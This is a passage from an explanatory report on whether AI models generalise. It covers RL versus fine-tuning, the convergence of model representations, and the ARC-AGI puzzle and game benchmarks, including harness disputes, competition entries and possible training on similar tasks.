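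Huan and colleagues reduced the model's internal activity to its two main directions of variation and measured how far the average moved during training. On mathematics problems it moved 19.2 units with supervised fine-tuning and 8.5 with RL, and on other reasoning tasks it moved 6.7 and 3.5. They argue that RL transfers better because it changes the representation less. But the shifts were almost the same, at 38.2 and 36.9, in the last group of tasks, where the scores differ most, so the size of the shift cannot explain that difference.

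When asked to write a resignation email, the fine-tuned model produced 158 tokens that the original model would have ranked differently, compared with 14 for the RL model. Many of the 158 were words like "Wait" and "Alternatively", which suit a long calculation. Some of the lost points may therefore reflect a habit of overthinking simple requests rather than lost knowledge.

The experiment compares two training methods that differ in more than the reward. The fine-tuned model learned to copy another model's writing, while the RL model learned from its own. Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions might have done less damage. RL also does not always transfer. In the 2026 experiments by He and colleagues, RL on single operations did little to improve performance on sequences of the same operations.

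Narrow RL can also train specialists whose skills a single model then learns. Physical Intelligence used RL to train separate robot models to make espresso, fold laundry and build boxes, then included recordings of these specialists in π0.7's training data. Ai and colleagues found that π0.7 matched the specialists' success rates and was faster than they were on the hardest laundry and on boxes. When trained without recordings of robots working autonomously, which included the specialists' attempts, it did worse on all these tasks. One model can thus learn what several narrow ones learned, although this does not show that practice with espresso improves laundry folding.

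### Whether large models converge on one representation

Sharing a representation would help widely if almost all tasks needed the same one. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks are converging on such a representation. They found that as vision models and language models get larger, the two kinds match more closely in which things they represent as similar. For example, a vision model might place a picture of a fork nearer to a picture of a knife than to one of a cow, and a language model might do the same with captions. They suggest that both kinds are approaching a shared statistical model of reality.

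*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) sets out what such a model would contain. Each event has a vector, and multiplying the vectors of events a and b together (their dot product) gives

PMI(a, b) = log( P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ),

which is positive if the two occur together more often than chance would predict. Forks and plates occur together in both photographs and text, so models of either could learn to place them close together. The paper accepts that representations are becoming aligned but rejects the "Platonic" explanation. The probability distribution of events in the world is not itself a representation, so it is unclear what the models are supposed to be converging to.

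Other critics question the measurements. One common measure takes an item x, finds its k nearest neighbours in model A and in model B, and calculates the share that appear in both lists:

overlap = |N_A(x) ∩ N_B(x)| / k.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that the finding that better models are more alike holds only for this measure. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger and colleagues, 2026) challenges the evidence on technical grounds. According to the summary of this argument in *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), some of the apparent convergence may come from chance correlations, which can arise more easily as models grow.

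Even real convergence would not show that the shared representation is useful. Two classifiers that both learned to identify cows by the grass would have similar representations, and both would fail to recognise a cow on a beach. *The Concept of Representation in ML* argues that measuring which internal states go with which inputs cannot determine whether a state stands for a cow or for "cow or grass". The paper recommends studying how a model uses its representations in tasks. The robot experiments do this when they remove one source of data and measure what the robot can no longer do. In the mathematics experiment, shifts of similar size accompanied opposite changes in performance.

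## Learning unfamiliar puzzles and games: ARC-AGI

Physical Intelligence had to search old recordings to find out how new an air fryer was to its robot. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed a way to avoid this problem with ARC-AGI, a collection of puzzles that each follow a different rule. A system still has to work out the rule of the next puzzle, no matter how many it has solved.

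### Skill and the experience behind it

Chollet objected to measuring intelligence by skill at a particular task. A developer can raise a system's skill with more training data or hand-written knowledge without making it any better at learning. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Much simplified, his formula is

efficiency = generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience),

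averaged over many tasks that the system learns. Generalisation difficulty is how much the test situations differ from those the system learned from. Priors are what the system knew before it started, and experience is what it saw of the task while learning. In these terms, the reviewer who called the Frostbite contest unfair was objecting to the human player's larger priors.

To keep prior knowledge as equal as possible, Chollet limited the puzzles to what psychologists call core knowledge, which almost everyone has from an early age. It includes the ideas that objects stay in one piece, that shapes can be symmetrical and that one thing can be inside another. The puzzles contain no words and require no facts about the world, so when a system fails, a lack of outside knowledge is unlikely to be the reason.

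### From grids to games

An ARC-AGI puzzle consists of a few pairs of coloured grids, each showing a pattern before and after some change. The solver must produce the "after" grid for a new pattern and has two attempts. In one public puzzle, the "before" grids are three cells by three and the "after" grids are nine by nine. The rule is to replace every coloured cell with a copy of the whole small grid, and every empty cell with nine empty ones. An X made of five cells therefore becomes a large X made of five small ones, with 25 coloured cells. Simply enlarging the X would give 45, so one example is enough to rule that out.

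Chollet later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark and holds competitions. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has the same format, but its puzzles often combine several rules. According to the foundation's report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people need about 30 seconds on average for a puzzle from the first set and about 300 seconds for one from the second.

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, replaces puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. There are no instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later ones combine what the player learned in earlier ones. In one game, the player has to find a way through a maze and deal with guards and moving patrols.

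The foundation took two precautions against shortcuts. It checked for games that were too similar by testing whether one program could solve two of them while being less than half as long as two separate programs combined. It also had a program press random keys up to a million times, and required that this never complete a level after the first.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with how many people need. About 500 members of the public tried the games, and the baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. Thinking does not count as an action. The score measures Chollet's "experience" within the game, but not any practice beforehand.

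### The July dispute over settings

In March 2026, the best AI systems scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* later examined two models that scored 0.43% and 0.18%. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%.

OpenAI was surprised that GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly on ARC-AGI-3, since the model had solved an open problem in mathematics and completed a Pokémon game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low scores to the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

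OpenAI built a harness that kept the model's reasoning and, instead of deleting older material, had the model summarise it, a method called compaction. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated from the game records that the average human tester would score 48%, about ten percentage points more than the model. The human figure is well below 100% probably because testers got no credit for levels they gave up on and lost points for being slow.

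In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rejects harnesses that developers build for the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that every customer can use, as long as the tester reports them and the cost. The headline's comparison is doubtful because OpenAI's 38.3% came from the public games, while Opus 5's 30.2% seems to come from the hidden ones used for the official ranking. The public games are probably easier, since GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 13.3% on them and 7.8% in the official ranking, both with the official harness.

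### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

In September the foundation tested GPT-6 Astra with both its Standard harness and the Provider Adapter. In the Standard harness, the model chooses which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results on the semi-private games, which the foundation keeps from the public but uses to test companies' models. Reasoning effort sets how much the model thinks. Costs are in thousands of dollars.

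| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 50 | 23 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 38 | 21 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 48 | 19 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 41 | 19 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 37 | 18 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 26 | 17 |

In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, a very large rise from GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% two months earlier. Many reports compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9% instead. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that those two scores come from different harnesses, and that TNW's own launch coverage made the same mistake.

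With no reasoning effort, Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter, 34 points more than its best result in the Standard harness. If that setting leaves no hidden reasoning to preserve, the gain must come mostly from how the adapter handles the history of the game. The games may therefore have tested Astra's memory of what it had already worked out more than its ability to work out the rules.

Which harness is fairer depends on the comparison. People remember their plans from one move to the next, so the adapter is better for comparing a model with a person. The Standard harness treats every company's model alike. It also tests how well a model decides what to write down before forgetting everything else.

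In the adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation found that once a leading model has learned how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems could finish the games.

People are still much cheaper than Astra. The foundation paid them about $12.78 for each game they attempted. Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3* says the benchmark has 55 semi-private games, so if Astra's best run covered all of them, it cost about $340 per game. The score doesn't reflect this difference because it counts only actions.

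By late November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 Astra at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The list omits the harness used for each score and seems to mix them, since its 7.78% for GPT-5.6 is a Standard score, while its 97.46% for Gemini 4 Argon matches the adapter score reported by Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*. In the Standard harness, Faisal gives 81.2% for Fable 5.2, 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 49.8% for Gemini 4 Argon, so which company's model comes first depends on the harness.

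### Rules written as notes and programs

Astra made up a shorthand for each game in its notes. In a game with a rotating hub and parts of adjustable length, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered plan for moving the parts coloured 8 and 10. Other notes recorded which cell to click for each operation, or the player's position and the direction it faced. Other models had written similar notes, but the foundation found Astra's more precise and compact.

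The foundation also ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and execute code. In the maze game, Astra first wrote a program to find a path, then added one for combat and another for the patrols. A fourth program compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. The human testers had no such tools, so these results measure the model and its software together.

Several independent developers had built agents of this kind by July. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists three with scores of 99.0%, 99.9% and 100.0% on the public games. All three test their ideas about the rules against evidence. One of them, Retrodict, does so before making further moves. If M is a proposed set of rules, sₜ the state of the game and aₜ the action at move t, then M has to satisfy

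M(sₜ, aₜ) = sₜ₊₁

for every move recorded so far. A single wrong prediction is enough to reject it. This saves actions, because the agent can discard a bad idea by looking at old moves instead of making new ones. But anybody can play the 25 public games, so developers can tune an agent to them, and the foundation does not accept those scores as a measure of progress.

Vafa and colleagues had to infer what their orbit network had learned from its answers to new questions. A person can read Astra's proposed rules and check them against the game, though its notes may omit part of how the model chooses its moves. Gary Marcus, who has long argued for combining neural networks with symbols, called it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds symbolic world models. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, adds that nobody yet knows how robust this ability is, and expects many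 problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

### What competition entries added

The competitions show more clearly which added structure helps, because entries run without internet access and on limited hardware. The first winner, in 2020, solved about 20% of the original puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024, an approach called test-time training reached 53.5%. It adjusts a network's weights on the examples in each new puzzle before the network answers.

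NVARC, a team from the chip maker NVIDIA, won the 2025 competition with a score of 24.03% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. It used a 4-billion-parameter model, many artificial puzzles and test-time training. ARC Prize named 2025 the "Year of the Refinement Loop", after systems that produce an answer, then repeatedly check and improve it. The winner of that year's paper award applied this idea inside a network of only 7 million parameters, which feeds its current answer and some internal working back into itself and corrects both over several rounds. According to ARC Prize, the network scored about 45% on the original puzzles and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Refinement evidently made up for much of the network's small size on the original puzzles, but far less of it on ARC-AGI-2.

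A refinement loop can check a program by running it on the example input grids and comparing the results with the correct outputs. If a network instead draws the output for a new grid directly, the loop has no correct answer to compare it with. Passing the check does not guarantee that a program will work on the new grid, since a program that only lists the example answers also passes.

Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, a solver that searches for short programs that make few errors. It contains no neural network. It changes candidate programs at random, keeps the better ones, and uses hand-written pattern detectors to guide the search. AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 test puzzles, using about 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle.

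Case and Danger then combined AlexNot with NVARC and scored 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard. They conclude that the combination is better than either part alone, which is plausible because a solver that works differently can succeed where a network fails. But NVARC's 24.03% and AlexNot's 13.33% come from different sets of puzzles, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. When *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) reran several NVARC configurations unchanged, their scores typically varied by about two points, so chance alone probably does not explain the improvement.

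In December 2026, Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won the ARC-AGI-2 competition with 91.25%, and four teams passed the 85% required for the grand prize. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%. Faisal also reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard, a score that would have beaten every entry a year earlier.

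*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 on the public leaderboards. It uses Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion parameters, which Frieder compressed to run on the competition's hardware. For the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, several agents separately write and test programs, and another agent inspects their solutions and revises the answers. For the ARC-AGI-3 games, each agent tries a few moves at a time and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable code, so it can continue after its prompt fills up. The entry does not update the model's weights in response to the test games.

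*Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* used the same Qwen model in a different agent and scored 54.44% on ARC-AGI-2. Letting the agent write more on some puzzles raised the score to 56.67%, an increase small enough to be chance. The gap of about 30 points between this system and Frieder's is far too large to be chance. Frieder attributes the high scores to many complementary design and training choices, including RL in one of the selected entries for each competition. The agent design alone therefore does not account for the whole gap.

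The same approach works with the strongest commercial models. *Think Through a Bottleneck* (2026) reports that a system that repeatedly rewrites programs with Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 95.1% on ARC-AGI-2, at $8.71 per puzzle. Gemini 3 Deep Think, which spends longer reasoning, scored 84.6% at $13.62. This suggests that rewriting programs works better than reasoning for longer, though the two systems use different versions of Gemini. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8% on the foundation's own list, so developers may no longer need such a system around the best models.

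Alexis Fox and colleagues, whose paper took first place in 2026, gave a model its complete history of observations and actions and let it search that history with code. Recursive language models handle long texts similarly. As with Astra, the improvement came from giving the model better access to what it had already seen.

### How far the scores reach

The most favourable reading is that the leading models can now learn unfamiliar tasks in general. Results on the hidden games support this reading, because guessing almost never completes the later levels and a player has to combine rules it discovered earlier. Astra also beat most people on the measure the foundation had chosen to expose a lack of understanding. The foundation's forecasts turned out too cautious. In April, *ARC-AGI-3* still called highly efficient adaptation that leads to fundamental innovation "well outside our reach".

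A less favourable reading is that developers trained their models on very similar tasks. The foundation believes this happened with the grid puzzles. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, then repeat this millions of times. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's output labelled one cell "Green (3)" and another "Magenta (6)". These are the standard colours for those numbers in ARC-AGI, but neither the benchmark nor the colours appeared in the prompt.

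That is good evidence that the model had seen ARC-AGI puzzles, but the public ones have been online since 2019, and knowing the colours does not solve a hidden puzzle. NVARC made similar puzzles in bulk, and practice on them was not enough by itself either. For the games, the foundation's analysis of Astra contains no comparable sign, but outsiders do not know what the model practised on. Its score would be the same if it had played a million invented games, but its efficiency by Chollet's definition would be much lower. People have also played games for years before they take the test.

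Some models do well on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and badly on the ARC-AGI-3 games. An October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on the puzzles and 5.81% on the games, and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% and 2.55%. The gap could come from training on the puzzles but not the games, or from a poor harness. Frieder's agents reached 75.56% on the games with an open model.

On the third reading, the models did learn the games, but it is unclear how much that shows about other tasks. The foundation takes this view. It calls Astra's results "meaningful progress towards generalization" but does not regard the model as artificial general intelligence, and it had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove that a system was. The games have fixed rules and goals, and the same action in the same state always has the same result. The next version, ARC-AGI-4, which the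 foundation plans to release in early 2027, is meant to test whether systems can come up with new ideas.

Fixed rules make learning much easier. If a button always does the same thing in a given situation, one press is enough to learn what it does. If it works only 70% of the time, measuring that rate to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 80 presses. Retrodict's check would also fail, because a correct rule would sometimes predict the wrong outcome. The games also change only when the player acts, while a greenhouse or a hospital patient keeps changing.

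GPT-6 Astra's results on another test, ACED-Repair, support this third reading. The test requires an agent to find out by experiment why a system is failing, and GPT-6 Astra passed only 43% of cases. Its nearly perfect performance on the games did not carry over to this kind of investigation, though the two tests differ in too many ways to isolate the cause.
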